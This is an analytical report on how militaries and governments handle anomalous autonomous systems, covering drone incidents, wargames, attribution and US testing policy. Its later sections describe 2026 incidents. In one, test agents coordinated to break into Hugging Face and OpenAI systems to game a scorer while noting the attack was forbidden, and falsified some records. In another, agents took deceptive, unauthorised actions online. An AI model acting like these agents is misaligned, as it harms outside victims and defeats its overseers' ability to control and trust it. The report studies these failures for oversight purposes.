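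If the result holds, the foreign captain in the frigate example can shoot down the approaching drone at less risk than she might fear. Shooting down a harmless drone does less harm when its owner is unlikely to retaliate. If that halves the harm, and failing to stop a real attack remains as bad as before, her action threshold falls from about 4.8% to 2.4%. Over time, though, owners' restraint could lead to more incidents, because states may send more drones near each other's forces and shoot at them more readily.

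Restraint may also depend on who lost the drone. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond as the participants did. The article also describes players choosing between a B-2 bomber and an uncrewed version. Some picked the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams wanted to send both. People who think a crew shows resolve may take an opponent's drone less seriously as a threat, which is risky if the opponent meant it as a warning.

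The finding probably does not extend to a drone that kills people by mistake. In the drone version of Lin-Greenberg's scenario, the United States lost equipment. If a malfunctioning drone hits a foreign warship and kills sailors, the other state has lost people, as in the crewed version, so its government can no longer hold back because nobody has died. It might still show restraint if it believed the drone had malfunctioned, but Lin-Greenberg compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft, which cannot show how much that belief would matter.

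Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, come closer to this situation. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, they varied how the work was divided between people and the machine and measured, among other things, how much participants blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Lushenko cites their work among studies suggesting that people tend to blame the machine when a human-machine team makes a mistake. That might protect an operator from criticism at home, but relatives of the dead and their government have less reason to care whether a person or a program made the error, and are more likely to hold the state that owns the machine responsible, as the cases in Pakistan and Poland showed.

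### Machine speed and unclear signals

When a drone flies off course, at least some people have time to discuss it before responding. If both sides have machines that can respond without human approval, a machine may respond before people have talked. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined this with a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis in which both sides had autonomous forces.

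The speed of those forces led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. Such signals are easy to misread. A crew cannot see a change in an opponent's software settings the way it can see bombers take off, and if it learns of the change, it may mistake it for preparation for an attack. Giving the machine more control also leaves less time to correct that mistake, which makes it more dangerous.

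A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses the RAND game points out that people will have to deter machines and machines will have to deter each other. Deterrence usually relies on an opponent weighing the consequences of the next step. A machine that follows a fixed rule will reconsider when the other side looks determined only if its programmers have told it to and it recognises the signal.

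The game shows how such a crisis could unfold, but not how likely it is. Researchers would need to run the same crisis with slower, human-controlled forces to separate the effect of machine speed from that of the scenario or the players. Wong and colleagues recommend wargames with more scenarios and suggest studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are an obvious place to start, although the Patriot crews were dealing with friendly aircraft rather than an opponent's machines.

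In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had more than 200 national security experts play through a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China that included an incident involving an AI-enabled weapon. The players could choose from 21 actions. Measuring how much the machine's involvement changed their choices would require a comparison group that faced the same incident with a weapon fired by a person.

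The researchers mainly wanted to know whether language models would play as people do. The models of early 2024 agreed with the human players on about half of the actions. Their aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just choose a team's moves, and the simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players. Newer models have long since replaced them, so their scores are little guide to what current systems would do. The older models' sensitivity to instructions is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to use simulated players to study human reactions to an accident.

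### Testing whether people believe in a malfunction

A captain approached by a foreign drone most needs to know whether it is malfunctioning or following orders. Horowitz and Kahn varied the source and quality of advice, Lin-Greenberg varied whether an aircraft had a crew, and Zwald and colleagues varied the machine's autonomy. None of these comparisons shows how much difference it makes when the machine's owner blames a malfunction.

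An experiment could give every group of participants the same incident, such as a drone that strikes a warship and kills two sailors. One group would hear that the owner blamed a software fault, another would see evidence that someone ordered the strike, and a third would get no explanation. The researchers could also vary when the explanation arrived, from a telephone call during the incident to a statement two days later, like India's in 2022. Comparing the groups' choices would show how much an early admission affects the response, which would help governments decide whether to let their officers call an opponent without waiting for permission.

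Participants in these experiments should include officers and officials from several countries. People may accept an ally's explanation that a system malfunctioned, as Estonia did when it believed Ukraine about a stray drone, but reject the same explanation from a rival. A study of Americans judging American equipment would not show that difference.

### The cost of too much distrust

These studies are evidence against the common assumption that people will simply do what a machine recommends. They provide much less evidence about the harm people cause when they ignore a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected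 that identification.

The aircraft identification experiments could not measure the loss from distrust well, because the algorithm's advice was right only about half the time. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have dropped to 50% by following every recommendation, and would have lost nothing by ignoring them all. The participants had no way of knowing that an algorithm described as having "extensive testing" was no better than chance. If the algorithm had been right 95% of the time, the same cadet would have made 18 more errors per 100 aircraft by ignoring it than by following it. To measure that loss, an experiment needs advice that is as reliable as its description suggests.

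In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Organisations can overreact in a similar way, as the Air Force may have done when it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire after the 2003 shootdowns.

Fear of blame may also give officers a personal reason to hold fire, whatever the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. But doctrine can reverse this incentive, as it did for the Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to fire early. Experiments that ask individuals for private answers leave out both pressures.

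An experiment can also leave out the most dangerous kind of reliance, which is overlooking a threat because the machine gave no warning. The experiment with the cadets tested whether they followed bad advice, but not whether they made this mistake. The watch at Tower 22 had an unknown object on its radar and no alarm to draw attention to it. Reliable equipment can make such lapses more likely. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A realistic test would therefore run for hours with almost nothing happening, and then show the crew one real threat that the machine had missed.

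## Attacks by AI agents with no clear author: a RAND exercise and the incidents of 2026

Participants in the aircraft and wargame experiments usually knew whose machine they were judging. In a 2025 RAND exercise, by contrast, players had to respond to a deadly cyberattack without knowing whether it came from a state, a terrorist group or AI agents acting on their own. A real case raised the same problem on a much smaller scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably its own.

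### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game. The 11 to 14 players in each run acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security.

In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without being told who the attacker was. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knew their motives, and they did not communicate.

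The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected author | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agents acting on their own | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

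The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been damaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee thinks China is 50% likely to be responsible, and that striking China by mistake would be nine times worse than leaving a real Chinese attack unanswered. The threshold for striking is then 90%, so the committee should hold back and look for better evidence.

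Players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label is slightly too strong, because isolating a data centre also cuts off any hospital that depends on it. The players recognised this and wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they doubted that the government knew which systems those were or could get their owners to act in time.

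Fear of another attack pushed the players towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because a committee may feel the most pressure to act when it doesn't know who attacked. Evidence about how the attack worked, and which other systems have the same weakness, could relieve some of that pressure even if it doesn't identify the attacker.

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. When they discussed what to tell the public, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

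RAND compiled the players' requests into a list of things the government might develop:

- staff who can analyse an AI system quickly, trace its owner and judge whether an attack was deliberate
- backups for critical infrastructure, and communications that an attacker has not compromised
- a plan, written in advance, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down
- a back channel to China about AI agents that nobody controls

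These are sensible requests, but nobody has yet shown that they would help. RAND plans to test some of them by giving future players the capabilities these players lacked.

An exercise like this shows how people reason about an event, not how likely the event is. Rich Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The designers chose a loss-of-control scenario because the consequences could be very large. In the second turn, they told the players that AI agents were responsible. Real officials would probably hear this as one agency's assessment, and some would still suspect China.

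The exercise also had no comparison group, unlike Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Every group heard the same story, and the differences in the table come from what players said they would do in each case. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, so the results may partly reflect how researchers think a cabinet would reason.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

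According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining records of what the agents had done. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

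| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents in an earlier run of the same test; the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
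| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts a new investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings on why the agents did it |

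Hugging Face learned what had happened much faster than it learned who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. The company's staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but they did not know which model the attacker had used. They suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both suggestions fit a human attacker who had deliberately used AI. The disclosure did not mention that an AI company might have lost control of a test.

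OpenAI did not suspect itself either, and on 17 July it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. The navy that lost the Fire Scout in 2010 could rule out a hostile order by asking its own people, but an owner can do that only if it knows that one of its own systems is missing.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for the link. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack, and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because someone could have hacked OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there. OpenAI's records made that explanation much less likely.

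The final step therefore took about a day, and most of the nine days passed before anyone at OpenAI had a reason to look for a connection. A habit of promptly comparing records with other companies might have saved much of that time, whereas better tools for analysing an attack would have saved little. Acting on earlier warnings would have saved more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The responders of 27 June had already traced the odd activity to test agents exchanging messages without permission, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were.

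Nine days is probably quick for such a case. The victim had published an account, the owner investigated and cooperated, and both companies kept detailed records. A government whose secret programme had gone wrong might do none of this. RAND's players got their answer after a week, and they were discussing a response to an act of war before it arrived.

The July break-in makes the attribution problem in RAND's exercise more credible, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the scenario. Nobody died, and the agents did not take over factories or spread beyond anyone's control. They ran on computers controlled by OpenAI, which could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

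### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

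In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting harm.

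Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and set them a hacking task. But in October Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models and said that several of these actions had occurred in regular use, though with minimal effects.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Unlike Hugging Face, it knew from the start whose agents to stop, because the suspicious data was leaving its own network. The maintainer of the software project, however, saw only messages that seemed to come from people, and had no reason to suspect an AI agent, let alone one that a British government institute was testing.

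### What "intent" can mean for a machine

The claim that the agents intended to attack Hugging Face could mean that the agents pursued a goal, that a person authorised the goal, or that the agents knew they were breaking a rule. People often treat these as one claim, although each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from July 2026 | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursued a goal | Agents changed their methods when something blocked them, and wrote down what they were looking for | Partly Hugging Face, mostly OpenAI |
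| Someone authorised the goal | OpenAI had ordered a hacking test, but investigators found no instruction to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| The system was aware of breaking a rule | Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most continued | OpenAI |

A machine pursues a goal, in a loose but useful sense, if it keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach a particular result. The agents in July tried one approach after another for days, whereas the runaway Reaper of 2009 only held its course.

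When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility on 21 July, it said that the agents were looking for the solutions to their test. METR later found that most were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main goal was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications closely, and the goals overlapped a great deal, since 97 of the agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. Either way, the agents were using Hugging Face to try to pass a test.

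They were also mistaken about how the test worked. Agents had found a shortcut to the answers early on, but believed the scorer would reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. The attack gained the agents nothing, so an investigator who started by asking who benefited would have been unlikely to find them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR's findings are consistent with this. But some agents did receive orders from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The July records contain many such orders, and an outsider who saw only those might think they came from an organised group of people.

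OpenAI still bears some responsibility even though it did not order the attack. It had trained the model to persist, reduced its safeguards and resumed testing after two alerts. These choices suggest carelessness, which a victim may reasonably want to punish, but carelessness is different from ordering an attack.

Whether an attack was authorised matters most to a foreign government and is also the hardest question to check from outside. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France who played through a crisis over a misused AI model had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about it. METR had far better access, with about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. Even so, OpenAI decided which dates the investigation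 would cover and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it noted any important removals.

METR found agents writing that they knew they were hacking, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". A few held back and one refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One went ahead on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

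This evidence has limits. METR looked for signs of awareness in only 10 to 30 records at a time, so its findings show that such statements occurred but not exactly how often. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. A cautious reading is that the agents had written about the rule and that this mostly did not stop them from breaking it. The records do not settle whether the agents experienced anything or deserve blame.

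Though limited, the finding that many of the agents recognised Hugging Face was off limits suggests that clearer instructions alone would not have prevented the attack. An owner also needs barriers that work when an agent ignores its instructions.

The training helps explain why the agents ignored them. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common as it progressed. OpenAI had also given the agents tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. This makes the incident closest to a specification error, because OpenAI had rewarded persistence without foreseeing where it would lead. Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies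 to log such incidents routinely and, for the most serious ones, to have independent researchers investigate how training produced the agents' motives.

### Is it enough to know whether the act can be stopped?

Establishing all this took more than six weeks, which is far too long for anyone trying to stop an attack. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, proposes that control has failed if the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action in the time available, whatever the machine's intent. If they cannot tell whether they still have control, they should reduce what the system is allowed to do until they can.

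This would have been a good rule for OpenAI. On 27 June its staff had evidence that agents were exceeding their authority, and they could have paused the test without knowing why. Like an order to take cover at Tower 22, a pause would have caused so little disruption that even a small chance of a break-in justified it. A pause that lasted until staff understood the problem might have prevented the attack, which began two weeks later. Hugging Face's response also fits the rule, since it shut out the intruders without knowing whose they were.

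But Hugging Face could protect only itself. The agents kept running after 13 July and turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they gained control of a research cluster on 19 July. Only OpenAI could end the test, and it began doing so after its own alert. Identifying the owner matters partly because a victim has to find the owner to stop an attack at its source.

The stronger objection is that governments also have to deter the next attack, and it is hard to see what they could threaten to take from the July agents. Many of them ran for only a few days, and some deliberately ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for others. Their developer, however, can lose money, customers and its licence to operate. A government can deter a developer or a state without understanding the agent's goal, but it has to know whose agent it was. The one exception RAND's players raised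 was discouraging other states from exploiting the crisis, which makes sense whoever launched the original attack.

Retaliation requires more than identifying the agents' owner, because the owner may not have ordered the attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could have traced them correctly to the United States and still been wrong to treat the break-in as an American attack. A state that attacks with AI agents can also claim more believably now that they escaped from a test, because the incident set a precedent.

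An owner can make that claim more convincing by doing things that a guilty state would avoid. OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after it found the link, shut down the research model and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. A state that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to open its records, since they might contain the order. Refusing to open them would prove little, as would an owner's silence, because a military that had lost control of secret agents would also want to keep foreign investigators out.

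Usually a government can contain an attack first and decide on retaliation later, as Pakistan did with the BrahMos. It can't separate the two decisions so easily if the agents keep attacking from a data centre in another country. Disabling the data centre by force might stop them, but it would also be an attack on that country, whether or not anyone there had authorised what the agents were doing. Asking the agents' owner to switch them off would be much safer, but the government would need to know who the owner was. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI's agents were still running, and neither company knew that OpenAI was the one that could stop them.

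## Rules and agreements written before the anomaly

An officer with eight minutes to deal with a drone that isn't responding to commands as expected has no time to work out who may stop it, how far to trust it and whom to call. Armed forces try to settle these questions beforehand through design rules, tests and standing orders, and governments try to do so through agreements with their rivals. The main American rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose broad definition of "failure" came up in the frigate example. The January 2023 version replaced one from 2012.

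### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive applies several safeguards against unexpected behaviour:

- Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must test again after the software changes.
- A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator.
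- Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces field it.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

The limit on time and area helps most in the first minutes of an anomaly, because it works without a diagnosis. A weapon set to break off when it leaves its area will do so whether it strayed because of a broken sensor or a badly chosen waypoint. But the area limit depends on accurate position data. If an opponent feeds the weapon false navigation signals, it may attack outside the area while its own records show it inside. Consulting the operator also requires a working link, so a weapon that has overrun its limits and lost its link can only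 break off.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons did not require a human in the loop. That version did not ban autonomous weapons either, and the 2023 revision kept the same approach. The revision requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves open how much is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it left such terms ambiguous and still allowed waivers of senior review.

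Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description, so the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would be exempt from the review, though it would still have to be tested. The exemption makes some sense, because these weapons have to react in seconds and people can watch them. However, crews were also watching the Patriot systems in 2003, and a reviewer might have asked how the software would tell a missile from an aircraft coming in to land.

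The directive does not cover many of the machines in earlier cases, because it excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and software that is not part of a weapon system. It would not have covered the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington, the drone boat that capsized a towboat, or the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship. If the frigate's patrol drone is unarmed, the directive does not cover it either, but the drone may provoke the foreign captain as much as an armed one would, because she can't see whether it is armed.

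The rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update or whether a new version would keep the limits on time and area. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy. It also noted that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This removes another source of rules written in advance, from suppliers that may know their systems' weaknesses better than the buyer does.

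### The January strategy and the October audit

Pentagon policy as a whole put more emphasis on speed in 2026. In a January memorandum, the Pentagon promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report from KIOS. In a speech the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

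The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. But it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

On 14 October the GAO, the congressional audit agency that had examined NORAD's computers in 1981, published a review of how the department follows its guidelines for responsible AI. Its auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding.

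Those three answers matter most for anomalies. Unless someone records how a system normally behaves, a commander can't tell whether odd behaviour is new, and investigators have little to examine afterwards. "Don't know" doesn't mean "no", and KIOS notes that some projects were at an early stage. But engineers need to plan for monitoring early because they have to build data recording into the system.

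Ten projects are too few to support firm conclusions about the more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the share of officials who don't know could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The guidelines also carry less weight than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, described them as a memo, not a department instruction, so an official whose project is not a weapon may have no firm obligation to arrange monitoring.

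The office that should help these officials is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. A working council could pass a warning about a fault from one team to others that use the same model. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

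### Why AI agents strain existing tests

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Whether existing methods can support such a promise is the subject of a review by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken:

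| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They can group similar actions and test one from each group | Agents put together new actions as they work | Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that protects the main attack both count as "reassigning a unit" |
| They know what information the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult | An agent tracking ships decides for itself which gaps to fill |
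| The system's connections stay fixed | Tools and other agents join after certification | An ally's system joins a coalition network with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow | Two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans |
| A test result stays valid until someone changes the system | Memory alters behaviour without any software update | A relieving officer inherits the agent's guesses mixed with its observations |
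| The goal stays the same | Agents adjust priorities as events unfold | An agent reorders tasks after new intelligence, or after misreading an order |
| Tested parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other free text | Supply and strike plans each work alone but assume different troop positions |
| A person can supervise | Agents act faster and on more things than a person can follow | An officer approves nearly every proposal |

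In the example of reordered tasks, an agent that has adapted well produces the same output as one that has misunderstood its orders, so the commander can't tell from the output alone which has happened. Richard and colleagues point out that each level of command passes the change down to the next. The agent could attach the report that prompted each change, so that an officer could check whether the report justified the reordering. This would catch some misreadings, but only if the attached report had actually caused the change.

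Long chains of steps also make it hard to infer an agent's reliability from tests of its parts. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of 50 steps finishes without an error only about 61% of the time. Real errors are often linked, so this estimate is doubtful, and testers have to run the whole chain many times.

The routine approvals in the last row come from a scenario in which an agent keeps proposing new assignments as units move and take losses. The agent sets the pace, so the officer has the least time for each proposal when the fighting is heaviest. As the proposals prove reliable, the officer comes to approve them out of habit, until the agent is in effect making the decision.

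A high approval rate doesn't show whether an officer is reviewing proposals carefully. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are bad. A careful officer who rejects exactly those 20 and a bored one who rejects 20 at random both approve 98%, but the bored officer will usually let all the bad ones through. Richard and colleagues want commands to record rejections and the reasons for them. Planting a few bad proposals would measure the officer's attention more directly, but someone would have to be able to withdraw them before units moved.

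Testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent is reliable for one job under stated conditions. A separate program can check each action against written rules and block violations, such as reassigning a protecting unit without a named officer's approval. Test results can also have an expiry date. Using a second AI model to grade the agent is riskier. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false positives by up to 90%.

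The review's argument is based on documents, supplemented by a dozen expert interviews. It included no tests of agents, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Its assessment of remedies also leaves out human supervision, although that is the assumption a commander depends on most.

US Army Cyber Command extends its agents' independence step by step. This fits the review's recommendation of staged fielding, which matters more in cyber operations because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them. Under such a scheme, an agent might first only suggest actions, then carry them out with approval, and later act alone within one network. Each stage provides some evidence for the next, but that evidence is limited. An agent that makes no serious error in 300 supervised actions could still have a serious error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 serious errors a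 day if it took 10,000 unsupervised actions. Commanders also need to be willing to move an agent back a stage when its software or task changes.

### Deciding what to do before deployment

Testing will miss some faults, so commanders also need to decide how to respond when a system misbehaves. They could record their instructions before deployment. For the frigate's drone, the record might read: "If the drone ignores a recall within 30 kilometres of a foreign ship, warn the ship by radio immediately. If the drone is still approaching after two minutes, shut down its engine." The commander can then weigh the choice calmly, and the operator need not use any of the eight minutes to ask permission. Investigators could also see from the record what the commander had wanted. But whoever writes the instructions has to guess what will go wrong. The drone boat's rule about keeping 80 metres from other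 objects was sensible until somebody tied it to another boat, so the record should also name a person who may depart from the instructions.

A different proposal is to treat an autonomous system as a handler treats a working dog. A handler trains with the animal, learns what its behaviour means, keeps it on a leash where a mistake would be serious, and answers for what it does without anyone having to prove what the dog intended. For machines, this would mean certifying the operator and the system as a pair, and recertifying them when either changes. Kate Darling argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better comparison for robots than people are.

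The comparison with dogs suits a soldier with one ground robot better than an officer responsible for hundreds of software agents. Unlike dogs, agents can change overnight because of an update, and many can have the same fault at once if they are copies of one model.

Commanders could also be made fully responsible for the risks of their agents, so that nobody could blame the software for a bad outcome. American doctrine already comes close. According to NDTV, the revised targeting document makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Full responsibility gives commanders a strong reason to ask hard questions before accepting a system, but it is fair only if they can refuse the system or switch it off. For example, programmers chose the Patriot criteria that a landing Tornado jet met, and a commander in Kuwait could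 not have rewritten them. Holding commanders responsible for everything could also leave developers with too little responsibility, or make officers avoid useful machines.

The Eurasia Review standard from the OpenAI case, that people must be able to stop a system in time whatever its intent, can be written as

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the system < time until serious harm

If the frigate's crew needs one minute to notice the drone's turn, three to decide and one to shut down the engine, the response will take five of the eight minutes available.

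This standard is probably the most useful of the four for an officer on duty, because an exercise can measure everything on the left-hand side. The exercise should include jamming, or the measured times will be too short. Recorded instructions make the standard easier to meet because they shorten the time to decide. However, stopping a system can do harm, as when a crew switches off an air defence battery during a real attack. The standard also does not help the foreign captain, who cannot know how quickly the frigate can stop its drone.

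### The argument over speed

Hegseth's case for speed is strong in some situations. A machine that recognises a missile ten seconds sooner can save a crew, and crews must fight without it while a committee reviews it. An opponent who fields such machines first may win before a slower force can respond. The targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason the United States may need completely autonomous systems.

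Deciding quickly in battle doesn't require hurried testing, because testing happens beforehand. Testing does delay the system's arrival, and the lives lost during the delay can be weighed against the accidents that testing prevents. Suppose a new system would save two lives a month, and three months of testing would cut the chance of a friendly fire accident that kills 20 people from 50% to 10%. The delay would lose six lives and the tests would save eight on average, so testing would be worthwhile. If the system would save three lives a month, the delay would lose nine, and it would be better to field the system at once. These figures are invented, but they show why neither testing first nor fielding first is right for every weapon. The directive allows for cases where fielding first is better, since the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

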